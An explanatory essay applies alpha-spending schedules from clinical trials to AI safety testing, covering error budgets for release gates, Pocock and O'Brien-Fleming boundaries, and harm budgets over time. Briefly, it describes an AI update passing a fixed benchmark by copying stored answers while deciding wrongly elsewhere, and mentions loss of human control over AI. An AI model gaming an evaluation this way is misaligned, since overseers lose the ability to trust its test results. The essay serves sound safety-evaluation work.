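# Alpha-spending functions from clinical trials as schedules for AI risk

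## Why a safety test repeated many times needs a budget

An AI developer tests each new release of a model for safety and deploys it if it passes. Each test has some chance of passing a model that it should have stopped, and a developer who ships twenty releases takes that chance up to twenty times. Statisticians faced the same problem in clinical trials decades ago. A trial's organisers want to analyse the results several times before the last patient has enrolled, and each analysis is another opportunity to conclude, by luck, that a useless drug works. Statisticians therefore fix one total chance of a false positive, called alpha, for the whole trial and divide it among the analyses. An alpha-spending function gives the cumulative share of alpha that the trial may have used by each point.

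A developer could in this way ration the chance of approving an unsafe release by mistake, or the chance that the system does serious harm. The first is a statistical error much like the one in a drug trial, but for the second the clinical trial is mostly an analogy.

### The release test as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until the evidence against it is strong enough. In a drug trial, the null is usually that the new treatment makes no difference. For a release test, the cautious null is that the system is unsafe, because the developer then has to produce evidence that it is safe. Rejecting the null means approving the release.

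A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* defines it for medicine as a statistically significant result when the treatment has no real effect. If the null hypothesis is that an AI system is unsafe, a type I error means the developer approves a system that does not meet the declared standard. Alpha is the probability of that error when the system is unsafe. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis, which here means passing a safe system.

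Suppose a model must fail on fewer than 1 in 100 tasks of a given kind. The developer draws 300 such tasks at random and approves the model only if it fails on none of them. A model that fails on exactly 1 task in 100 passes with probability 0.99^300, about 0.049, so alpha is just under the customary 0.05. A model that fails on 1 task in 1,000 passes with probability 0.999^300, about 0.74, which is the test's power for a model of that quality. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) describes how trial designers usually choose the number of patients. They decide on the smallest difference between treatments that matters, fix a significance level, and choose how certain they want to be of detecting that difference (say 90%). They then calculate the number of patients from a formula. A developer can work out the number of test tasks in the same way.

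The share of deployed models that are unsafe is different from alpha, because it also depends on how many unsafe models are tested. With 1,000 releases, an alpha of 0.05 and a power of 0.8, if 100 of the releases are unsafe, about 5 of them pass alongside 720 safe ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 deployed models are unsafe. If 500 are unsafe, the same test passes about 25 of them alongside 400 safe ones, and the share is nearly 6%.

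In drug regulation, the null hypothesis can put the burden of proof on the applicant. A company that wants to show that its product delivers a drug to the body as the original does must reject the null that the two are not equivalent. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, use this case to study AI agents that carry out the analysis. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a release gate with the opposite burden. Its null is that nothing has changed since the last version, so a type I error is a false alarm that makes the developer hold back a release that was fine. Such a gate's protection against bad releases comes from its power, because a low alpha only limits false alarms. A developer who quotes "5% error" without naming the null has therefore not said whether the figure limits the chance of holding back a good release or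 of approving a bad one.

### What repetition does to the error

A passing test result for last month's release is weak evidence about this month's release. Sun and colleagues cite a benchmark on which an agent that tests hypotheses had a type I error rate of 0.082, against a target of 0.10. Replacing the agent's underlying model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised the rate to 0.780. So the developer has to test again after each update, and each test adds another chance of error.

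How fast the chances of wrongly passing an unsafe release add up depends on how much the tests have in common. In the simplest case, each release is tested on fresh data and the tests are independent. If twenty releases are all unsafe and each has a 0.05 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64. Sun and colleagues give the general formula 1 − (1 − η)^G, where η is the chance that each bad version passes and G is the number of updates. This probability approaches one as G grows.

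The scheduled analyses in a clinical trial, called looks, share most of their data, since the third look includes every patient from the second. The test statistic therefore moves only a little between looks, and a trial with no false positive at one look will probably have none at the next. The overall error, which is the chance of at least one false positive, still grows with each look. Pocock tabulates it for two equally good treatments, tested at the 0.05 level after equal numbers of new patients, and finds an overall error of 0.14 after five looks. The table below sets his figures beside those for independent tests.

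| Number of tests, each at 0.05 | Looks at one accumulating set of data | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

With unlimited looks, the probability of a false positive reaches one, so a patient enough investigator will always find a difference, even if none exists. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results before the end. Of the 38 whose investigators answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule.

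An AI developer can combine both patterns by testing a series of releases and rerunning the test on any one of them as more results come in. Switching to a different test after a failure can also raise the error rate. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, two methods for showing equivalence each have an error rate near 0.05, but trying the second whenever the first fails raises the rate to 0.0587.

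One line of probability theory covers all of these cases. The union bound states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

P(at least one wrong approval) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

Here α₁ is the alpha of the first test, α₂ that of the second, and so on. If the developer chooses alphas that sum to 0.05, the chance of ever making a wrong approval is at most 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent. That total is the error budget. Split equally over twenty tests, it gives each an alpha of 0.0025. If every test instead keeps an alpha of 0.05, the sum reaches 1 at the twentieth test, and the bound is too weak to rule anything out. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, face this problem because they want to certify control policies, trained in simulation, over a sequence of updates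 with no fixed end. Any constant alpha, however small, would eventually exceed the budget, so they release a fixed lifetime budget in shrinking portions.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the bound for AI systems that modify themselves, where the next candidate may depend on what happened to earlier ones. The proof requires the developer to set each alpha before seeing that test's data, and each test must be valid given all the history before it. Reusing a fixed benchmark for every release can easily break the second condition. Sun and colleagues give the extreme case of an update that always passes the benchmark because it copies the correct decision for every stored test case, but makes the wrong decision on all other data.

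A smaller alpha also reduces the test's power. In the 300-task example, an alpha of 0.0025 requires 597 tasks without a failure, and the model that fails once in 1,000 tasks now passes with probability 0.55 instead of 0.74. The developer can restore the power with a longer test that allows a few failures. Wu and colleagues computed a larger loss for a small real improvement and at most 512 observations. Their test had a power of about 29% at an alpha of 0.05, and under 5% at the alpha their schedule assigns to the tenth attempt.

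Whether a budget is worthwhile depends on how close the unsafe releases are to the limit. The figure of 0.64 assumes that every release is unsafe and as hard to catch as the test allows. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) reports a simulation with milder assumptions, in which an AI system comes up for certification 24 times and is acceptable about 70% of the time. When the unacceptable versions were exactly at the limit, a regulator who tested every version at the 0.05 level, with no budget, wrongly certified at least one in 23% of the simulated sequences. Wrong certifications were too rare to detect under any schedule, even without a budget, when the unacceptable versions had a failure rate of 8%, compared with 2% for the acceptable ones.

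The 300-task test behaves the same way. A model that fails on 3 tasks in 100 passes about once in 9,000 attempts, so the chance that at least one of twenty such models passes is about 0.2%, which almost anyone would accept. Wu and colleagues found something similar in synthetic runs of 40 rounds, where the null hypothesis was that an update brings no improvement. Testing each update at 0.05, without an overall budget, led to a wrong acceptance in under 4% of runs. Adding a budget reduced this to 0.2% or less, but nearly all of the errors it prevented were acceptances of updates that neither helped nor harmed, and the system with a budget ended with lower performance.

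So the case for an error budget rests mainly on the releases near the limit, and a developer seldom knows in advance how many there will be. A developer who adjusts a model until it barely passes the test can probably expect many.

### A limit on harm needs a period

An error budget limits mistaken decisions, whereas some AI safety proposals aim to limit the harm itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk systems should supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world and the uncertainty about those effects. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof or probability bound that the system meets the specification relative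 to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue for going beyond ordinary testing because testers can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. One objection is that nobody can model the world well enough to provide such a guarantee. They answer that any strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, though an explicit assumption can still be wrong.

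A specification such as "the probability of serious harm is below 1%" is incomplete because it does not name a period. If the 1% applies to each day, and the days are independent, harm within a year is about 97% likely. If it applies to a decade, the system is thousands of times safer. Engineers normally state the period. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that later engineering brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They suggest that society could set limits on AI as a maximum yearly frequency of adverse events of a given size.

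Risk over several periods depends on the hazard, which is the probability of harm in one period given that none has occurred before. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the hazard to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Small errors in a safety guarantee also accumulate. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%.

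Specifying a long period makes the meaning of a risk limit clear, but gives no reason to prefer one way of dividing the risk over that period to another. Suppose the limit is a 1% probability of harm over ten years. One operator could take about 0.1% of risk each year, while another could take 0.5% in the first year and spread the other 0.5% over the remaining nine. Both meet the specification, but in the first year the second operator may deploy a system five times as dangerous as any the first operator's plan would allow. The years also differ because the inputs a system meets drift away from those on which its developer tested it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to speed up this drift by creating unprecedented situations, so the evidence behind the later shares of the risk will be weaker unless someone renews it. A spending function is one way to specify how the total risk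 is divided over time.

### Established statistics, recent research and analogy

The statistical theory of repeated looks at data is established. The union bound is elementary, and designers of clinical trials have had workable corrections for interim analyses since the 1970s.

Research on using error budgets to approve AI updates is recent. Wu and colleagues name as a main forerunner a 2021 study by Feng, Emerson and Simon of how a regulator might approve successive changes to medical software that learns from data. Most of the work on general AI agents dates from 2025 and 2026. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines when a gate can keep its total of wrong acceptances finite and still let improvements through indefinitely. The proofs in this literature mostly combine older results, and the trials are small. Sun and colleagues ran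 their method twenty times for ten rounds on simulated studies. Wu and colleagues report one full learning run with two updates, of which the test accepted the first. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines published statistical components and states that there is no proof the combination is safe in an agent that proposes its own changes.

Dividing up the probability of catastrophe is an analogy to alpha spending. A trial statistician can calculate alpha from the design of the test, because the null hypothesis specifies how the data would be distributed if the drug had no effect. The probability that an AI system will cause a disaster next year cannot be calculated this way, so somebody has to estimate it. A budget for wrong approvals does not provide that probability either. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers updates that fail to improve the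 chosen measure and does not bound rare catastrophic losses.

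## How Pocock, O'Brien-Fleming and Lan-DeMets schedules work

The union bound lets a statistician divide an error budget among any set of tests, but part of the budget goes unused when the tests share data. Dividing a budget of 0.05 equally among five looks gives 0.01 per look. Proschan, Lan and Wittes calculate in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials* (2006) that five evenly spaced looks at that level produce a false positive in only 3.3% of trials of a useless drug. The unused 1.7 percentage points could have improved the trial's chance of detecting a drug that works.

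Stuart Pocock published a schedule in 1977, and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published another in 1979. Both use the whole budget in a trial with a fixed number of looks. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced the alpha-spending function, which removed the need to fix that number. All these methods use the known correlation between results at successive looks.

### How successive looks are related

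Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, considers a trial of two treatments that enrols its patients in equal groups. After each group, the statistician tests all the data collected so far. Let X₁ be the standardised difference between the treatments in the first group of patients alone, X₂ the difference in the second group alone, and so on. If the treatments are equally good, each X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The Xs are independent, because no patient belongs to two groups. The test statistic at look k combines them:

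Zₖ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₖ) / √k

Dividing by √k keeps the variance at 1, so each Z on its own is an ordinary z-score, with a 0.05 probability of falling above 1.96 or below −1.96. The statistics are correlated because the looks share data. The correlation between an earlier look j and a later look k is √(j/k). In a trial with five looks, the correlation is 0.71 between the first and second, 0.89 between the fourth and fifth, and 0.45 between the first and fifth.

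The groups do not have to be equal. The calculation depends on the information fraction, the share of the planned total evidence that the trial has collected at a look. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, divide the number of patients observed by the target number when comparing average outcomes, and the deaths observed by the deaths expected by the end when comparing survival. Proschan and colleagues describe a blood-pressure trial that planned for 132 patients in each arm and had results for 52 in one arm and 50 in the other, an information fraction of 0.386. The correlation between looks at information fractions s and t, with s the earlier, is √(s/t). The planned total cancels out of this ratio, so the statistician can calculate the correlation from the data in hand even if that total later turns out to be wrong.

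This structure holds, at least approximately, for comparisons of means, proportions and survival curves. DeMets and Lan note that some other statistics do not have independent increments and so require a more complicated calculation or a simulation.

### The boundaries of Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming

Pocock's schedule uses the same critical value, c, at every look. The statistician chooses c so that, if the treatments are equally good, the probability that any of the Zs goes beyond c in either direction is exactly 0.05. For five equally spaced looks, c is 2.413. A single test at that value has a false-positive rate of 0.0158, known as its nominal level. Dividing the 0.05 equally among the looks under the union bound, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction, would give each look a nominal level of 0.01 and a critical value of 2.576.

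Correlation between looks accounts for nearly all of the difference. Five independent tests could each have a nominal level of 0.0102 and keep the overall error at 0.05, which barely improves on 0.01. When looks are correlated, their false positives fall largely in the same trials, and each of these trials counts only once toward the overall error. A developer who tests each release on a fresh sample gets almost none of this benefit, because the tests share no data.

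The O'Brien-Fleming critical value falls with each look at the data. For five looks and a two-sided alpha of 0.05, it is 2.040 × √(5/k) at look k.

| Look | Equal Bonferroni shares: critical value (nominal level) | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.576 (0.01) | 2.413 (0.0158) | 4.562 (0.000005) |
| 2 | 2.576 (0.01) | 2.413 (0.0158) | 3.226 (0.0013) |
| 3 | 2.576 (0.01) | 2.413 (0.0158) | 2.634 (0.0084) |
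| 4 | 2.576 (0.01) | 2.413 (0.0158) | 2.281 (0.0226) |
| 5 | 2.576 (0.01) | 2.413 (0.0158) | 2.040 (0.0413) |

The formula looks less arbitrary when each Z is multiplied by the square root of its information fraction. The result is a running total, B, to which each new group of patients adds an independent amount. On that scale the O'Brien-Fleming boundary is flat, so the trial stops as soon as B passes 2.040 in either direction.

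Proschan and colleagues explain the advantage of a flat boundary over a simpler rule that Haybittle proposed in 1971. Haybittle's rule requires a z-score of 3 at each interim look and the usual 1.96 at the end. Suppose the z-score is 2.8 at the fourth of five looks, so the trial continues, and the results from the last group of patients then favour the placebo, with a z-score of −1. The final z-score is 2.06, so evidence against the drug has turned an inconclusive result into a positive one. This cannot happen with a flat boundary on B, because a total below the boundary only falls further when the next group's results go against the drug. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is the steepest one that avoids this inconsistency.

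Pocock's boundary makes it much easier to stop early but requires stronger evidence at the final analysis. A final z-score of 2.2 would count as significant in a trial with no interim looks, and also under O'Brien-Fleming, but not under Pocock. According to Proschan and colleagues, to keep 90% power with five looks, a trial must plan for 21% more patients under Pocock's schedule than with a single final test, against 3% more under O'Brien-Fleming. These are maximum sizes, and a trial that stops early needs fewer patients. O'Brien and Fleming had already reported in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979) that their procedure has virtually the same power as a single test. Proschan and colleagues add that trialists generally want stronger evidence for an early stop than for a late one, and that Pocock himself now cautions against his procedure.

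### The trial that led to spending functions

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 people who had survived a heart attack. An independent board planned to review deaths seven times and adopted O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries from a prepublication copy of their paper. DeMets and Lan recount that the board chose these boundaries partly because they required no increase in the planned sample. The board also had reasons to distrust early results, because the first patients to enrol may differ from later ones and the first comparisons include few deaths.

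At the fifth review the test statistic came close to the boundary. At the sixth it was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23. (For seven looks the O'Brien-Fleming constant is 2.063, and 2.063 × √(7/6) gives 2.23.) The board still debated whether to stop. The drug clearly helped over three years, but ending the trial would leave open whether patients should take it for five years or more. The board decided that it had to make the results public, and the trial stopped almost a year early.

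Critics later pointed out that the trial had not met the assumptions behind its boundaries, because the board met on calendar dates and the number of new deaths between reviews varied. Simulations by DeMets and Gail suggested that unequal spacing usually had little effect on the overall error with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. A harder problem was that the boundaries were calculated for exactly seven reviews, so they did not cover any extra review the board might have wanted, such as one between the fifth and sixth or one a month after the sixth.

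### From a fixed number of looks to a spending function

Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, solved the problem by specifying how fast the trial uses alpha instead of specifying the looks. Proschan and colleagues motivate the idea by comparing O'Brien-Fleming trials with four and eight looks, both with a one-sided alpha of 0.025. The four-look trial has used 0.0021 by the halfway point and 0.0105 by three quarters, while the eight-look trial has used 0.0018 and 0.0101. The number of looks hardly changes these figures, so both schedules must lie close to a single smooth curve.

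That curve has a simple formula. Imagine that the statistician watches the running total B continuously and rejects the null hypothesis if it ever rises to a level a. Once B has reached a, it is equally likely to be above or below a at any later time t. The probability that it has reached a by time t is therefore twice the probability that it lies above a at time t, which is 2 − 2Φ(a/√t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This probability must equal α when t is 1, so a must be z, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. The O'Brien-Fleming type of spending function, for a one-sided total of α, is

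α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Pocock's schedule has no such limit. As the number of looks grows, his constant critical value rises without end, and the trial uses nearly all of its alpha almost at once. Lan and DeMets chose a logarithmic curve that resembles his schedule for a moderate number of looks:

α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

By the halfway point, the Pocock type has used 62% of the budget, and the O'Brien-Fleming type has used about 11% if α is 0.05. The table gives the cumulative amounts for a one-sided α of 0.05, with the boundaries Lan and DeMets calculated for five equally spaced looks.

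| Information fraction | O'Brien-Fleming type: α used so far | Boundary for Z | Pocock type: α used so far | Boundary for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00001 | 4.23 | 0.0148 | 2.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.0019 | 2.89 | 0.0262 | 2.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.0114 | 2.30 | 0.0354 | 2.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.0284 | 1.96 | 0.0432 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.74 | 0.05 | 2.07 |

The original one-sided boundaries are close to these. Pocock's is 2.12 at every look, and O'Brien and Fleming's falls from 3.92 to 1.75. For a symmetric two-sided test, the statistician applies the method with α/2 on each side.

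### Working out the boundaries one at a time

With the Pocock-type spending function, the trial may use an alpha of 0.0148 at the first look, so the boundary is 2.176, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with that probability.

By the second look the trial may have used 0.0262 in total, which leaves 0.0114 for this look. The statistician needs the boundary c₂ for which

P(Z₁ is below 2.176 and Z₂ is above c₂) = 0.0114

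If Z₁ equals x, the probability that Z₂ exceeds c₂ is 1 − Φ(√2·c₂ − x), because the second look has twice the data of the first. A computer weights this probability by how likely each x is, adds up the results for every x below 2.176, and adjusts c₂ until the sum is 0.0114, which gives c₂ = 2.144.

A single test at 2.144 would have a nominal level of 0.0160, which is more than the 0.0114 available. The 0.0046 difference is the probability that the statistic is above the boundary at both looks. Those trials stopped at the first look, so their error has already been counted against the budget. Using the union bound, which ignores this overlap, would require a boundary of 2.28.

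With the O'Brien-Fleming type, the first boundary is 4.23 and the second is 2.89. The union bound would also give 2.89 for the second, because a trial of a useless drug almost never stops at the first look, so there is hardly any overlap between the two looks to recover. The gain over the union bound comes at later looks. At the final look, the trial has 0.0216 of its alpha left, and the boundary is 1.74, where the union bound would require a z-score of 2.02.

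The calculation for each later boundary works the same way. It starts from the distribution of the statistic among trials that have not yet stopped and carries that distribution forward to the next look. The numerical integration method dates from a 1969 paper by Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, and free software now performs it.

None of these steps uses the dates of future looks. Suppose a committee using the Pocock-type spending function decides after the second look to add one at an information fraction of 0.5. The cumulative limit at that point is 0.0310, so the extra look may use 0.0048. The cumulative limit at 0.6 is still 0.0354, so that look may now use 0.0044 instead of 0.0093. The total by the end of the trial is still 0.05.

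### Other shapes

Any increasing function that starts at 0 and ends at α will serve. DeMets and Lan list a family of functions, usually named after Hwang, Shih and DeCani, that lets a statistician choose the shape with a single number, γ:

α(t) = α(1 − e^(−γt)) / (1 − e^(−γ)), for γ other than 0

A positive γ spends more of the alpha early, and a negative γ spends more of it late. As γ approaches 0, the spending rate becomes constant. With γ = 1, the trial has spent 62% of its alpha at the halfway point, the same as under the Pocock type. With γ = −4 it has spent 12%, close to the O'Brien-Fleming type. That match is looser early in the trial. For a one-sided α of 0.05, the function with γ = −4 spends 0.0011 by an information fraction of 0.2, so a first analysis there has a boundary of 3.05, compared with 4.23 under the O'Brien-Fleming type.

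Lan and DeMets thought that the O'Brien-Fleming type could be too strict at the beginning, and suggested capping the boundary at about 3.5. The cap has little effect on the later boundaries. In their five-look example, it lowers the first boundary from 4.23 to 3.50, raises the second from 2.89 to 2.91, and leaves the other three the same to two decimal places.

### What the statistician must fix beforehand

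The statistician has to choose α and the spending function before monitoring begins, because someone who could change the function after seeing results could move the unspent α to wherever the trial looked most promising. DeMets and Lan add that the trial needs a clearly stated primary question and enough patients to answer it. For instance, a committee monitoring five-year mortality may make a different stopping decision from one monitoring the death rate.

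The trial also needs an estimate of its total information to calculate the information fraction. In a survival trial, this estimate is a forecast of deaths. If the forecast number of deaths occurs early, the trial reaches an information fraction of 1 and exhausts its alpha before the planned end. Proschan and colleagues describe how to avoid this by spending alpha according to calendar time. In their example, a six-year trial expects 100 deaths and has 25 after the first year. The statistician evaluates the spending function at 1/6, the fraction of the time that has passed. By the second year, 60 people have died and the forecast has risen to 150. The alpha available still depends only on the date, and the correlation between the two looks is √(25/60) whichever forecast is right.

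The number and timing of looks can change during the trial, as long as the reason is unrelated to the results. For example, a committee may move a meeting because its members are unavailable. But if it adds a meeting because the last z-score fell just short of the boundary, the calculation no longer strictly holds, because it assumes that the timing of looks doesn't depend on the data.

The harm from choosing look times based on interim results depends on the spending function. DeMets and Lan describe their 1989 study, in which the frequency of looks more than doubled once the interim results showed a strong trend. The effect on the overall alpha was very small with either the Pocock-type or the O'Brien-Fleming-type function. They also report a 1992 study in which Proschan, Follmann and Waclawiw searched for the worst case and found that an investigator who does everything possible to abuse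 a spending function can double alpha. With the most common functions, though, even the most calculated choice of times raised alpha no more than could reasonably happen by accident. The danger is greatest when the function rises sharply just after a look, because a short delay then releases a large amount of alpha.

These findings are reassuring when the spending function is smooth and the data form a single growing set. An AI developer who reruns an evaluation because a model nearly passed is in a similar position if the model is unchanged and the new results are added to the old ones. If the developer adjusted the model between runs, the new results describe a different system, and neither study covers that case.

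### Who looks at the results

Independent data monitoring committees, rather than the investigators who treat the patients, normally carry out the interim reviews. The Greenberg Report, made to the US National Heart Advisory Council in 1967, established the need for these committees. They weigh the interim results alongside everything else known about the trial and recommend whether to continue it.

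DeMets and Lan treat the boundary as a guideline. In their example, an AIDS drug has crossed the boundary for delaying the disease, but the trend in deaths goes against the drug, so the committee might sensibly continue the trial. A committee may also stop a trial that has crossed no boundary. DeMets and Lan cite the Coronary Drug Project of the late 1960s and early 1970s, where safety concerns led to early stopping without a significant result on the primary outcome.

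The two kinds of departure affect the error budget differently. If a committee continues after the statistic has crossed the boundary, and later decides that the drug does not work, it has made a false positive less likely. Lan and colleagues proposed that such a committee could recover the unused alpha by having the statistician treat the earlier boundaries as infinitely high and recalculate the later ones, which then become easier to cross. If a committee stops before the statistic crosses the boundary, the investigators cannot claim a statistically significant result.

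Committees also end trials that are unlikely to succeed. Lan and DeMets suggested a separate lower boundary for trials against a placebo, so that patients don't keep receiving a harmful drug just to prove that it is harmful. Committees can also use conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far. Proschan and colleagues say that trialists typically stop when conditional power, calculated as if the drug works as well as they originally hoped, falls below 10–15%. Stopping for this reason cannot produce a false positive, so it uses no alpha, but it makes the trial more likely to miss a drug that works.

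DeMets and Lan recommend two early looks at the data, before half of the information is in, to catch serious problems or unexpected benefits. They consider two or three more looks at equal intervals enough after that. Early looks mattered in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The trial stopped with less than 10% of the expected events recorded because the drugs proved unexpectedly harmful. Its board could review the data at unscheduled times and after unequal numbers of events because it had used a spending function, one somewhat less strict at the start than the O'Brien-Fleming type.

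### Current regulatory guidance

Regulators treat planned early stopping as a form of adaptive design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* in November 2019. One concern in the guidance is that people running a trial can work out the interim results from the decisions that follow. *FDA's Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* gives the example of an interim analysis that leads to a larger sample. The sponsor can tell the trial sites that enrolment has not yet reached its target, without revealing the new target.

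On 25 June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, endorsed a draft of its E20 guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The draft defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on accumulating data, as Eglovitch (2025) reports in *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials*. The statistical theory also separates what a sponsor settles beforehand from what may respond to the data. The draft also covers control of the type I error and the estimation of treatment effects, according to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*.

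E20 is not yet binding. The FDA published the draft, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), for comment in September 2025 with the label "Not for implementation". Drug companies and European industry groups have praised it overall but object to having to justify their choice of an adaptive design (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). The council's assembly met in June 2026. The Swiss regulator Swissmedic's summary, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, lists an annex on good clinical practice as the final guideline adopted there and gives 17 and 18 November 2026 as the dates of the next assembly. E20 therefore appears still to be a draft, and the FDA's 2019 guidance remains in place for American trials.

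## Deciding what the AI budget counts

The committee that monitors a clinical trial doesn't have to decide what its budget counts, because the trial tests one treatment to answer one question. Spending risk on AI can mean three things. A developer might test one finished model in stages and ration the chance of wrongly approving it. A developer might test a long series of models and ration the chance of wrongly approving any of them. Or a developer or a government might ration the chance that AI systems do serious harm, which requires a harm budget instead of an error budget. The clinical mathematics applies in full only to the staged testing of one model.

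### One model tested in stages

Suppose a developer freezes a model, tests it on 1,000 tasks a week for five weeks, and can approve it at the end of any week. The budget is the probability of approving the model at one of these five looks if it is unsafe, and the developer uses some of it at every look where approval is possible. After two weeks, 2,000 of the 5,000 tasks are done, so the information fraction is 0.4. Each week's results add independent evidence about the same model, as each new group of patients does about the same drug, so Lan and DeMets's method applies without changes.

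Internet companies face the same problem when they show some users a new version of a product and others the old one. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses alpha spending, with a two-sided O'Brien-Fleming-type function, as a baseline method for deciding when to stop such an experiment and whether to launch the new version.

Safety tests with rare failures leave less room for early approval. A model passes the test of 300 tasks only if it fails on none. A model that fails on 1 task in 100 has a 22% chance of completing the first 150 tasks without a failure. That is more than four times the whole budget of 0.05, so no spending function could permit approval at the halfway point. But the developer can stop at the first failure, because the model can no longer pass, and stopping to reject it uses no alpha. A model that fails on 3 tasks in 100 would be rejected after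 about 33 tasks on average. Interim looks therefore save much more time on bad models than on good ones. When the decision depends on so few failures, the normal approximation behind the published boundaries is also poor, so the statistician should use exact binomial probabilities.

The schedule ends when the developer changes the model, because a retrained model is a new hypothesis.

### A series of models

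For a series of models, the budget is the chance of ever approving one that does not meet the standard. The developer uses part of it each time a new candidate is tested. Statisticians call this problem online multiple testing. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (Xu and Ramdas, 2021) describes it as testing a possibly endless stream of hypotheses, such as that each of many Alzheimer's drugs is no better than a placebo. The analyst must set the alpha for each test before seeing its result, cannot revise a decision later, and may not learn for years which discoveries were false. An AI developer faces much the same problem, although it sometimes finds out that a release was bad.

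Confusingly, this literature also calls its simplest rule alpha-spending. The analyst chooses a sequence of shares γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to at most 1 and gives test i an alpha of αγᵢ. This is just the union bound, because tests of different models on fresh data lack the correlation that allows less strict thresholds for repeated looks at one trial. The remaining budget can only fall, and after enough tests the allotments are so small that almost nothing can pass, which Xu and Ramdas call alpha-death.

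Running successive versions of a model on the same tasks would make their results correlated, but a developer can't use this to recover some of the clinical gain without knowing the exact correlation. In a trial, the correlation follows from how many patients two looks share. Between two versions of a model, it depends on how much the update changed the model's behaviour, which nobody knows beforehand. The developer is therefore left with the union bound, which holds whatever the correlation is, as long as each test is valid.

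*The Online Closure Principle* (2022) proves that a version called closed alpha-spending is never worse than the plain sum and sometimes better, without weakening the guarantee. Its schedule moves to the next, smaller allotment only after a test does not reject its null hypothesis, which here means the candidate failed. Suppose the total is 0.01 and the allotments halve each time, starting at 0.005. The plain rule gives the third candidate 0.00125 regardless of the first two results, but closed alpha-spending gives it 0.005 if both earlier candidates passed.

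This is valid because the guarantee covers only the chance of at least one wrong approval. If the first two candidates approved were safe, approving them was not an error and required none of the budget. If either was unsafe, the event the budget was meant to make unlikely has already happened, and no later allotment can change that.

Several research groups have built gates for AI updates that use budgets of this kind. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which uses one, points out that the schedule limits false acceptances but does not guarantee that a beneficial update will pass. It therefore recommends reporting the error rate together with the chance of accepting an update that brings a stated amount of improvement.

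An error budget also counts every wrong approval equally, whether the model is slightly over the permitted failure rate and the developer withdraws it after a day, or the model is dangerous and runs for a year. To reflect that difference, the budget has to count harm.

### The probability of harm

A harm budget limits the probability that something bad happens in the world, and a system uses it up by operating, whether or not anyone reviews its safety. A developer who cancels a safety review therefore saves none of the budget, whereas a clinical trial committee that cancels an interim look at the data spends no alpha on it.

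A pause in development still uses up some of the risk budget. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the risk of having a model of a given capability in use, which accumulates over time, from the risk of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each advance. A pause stops only the second. In the paper's scenario, whose numbers come from forecasters' judgments rather than measurements, a one-year pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard if safety research achieves nothing during it. The same pause taken late, with a far more dangerous model in use, would add much more.

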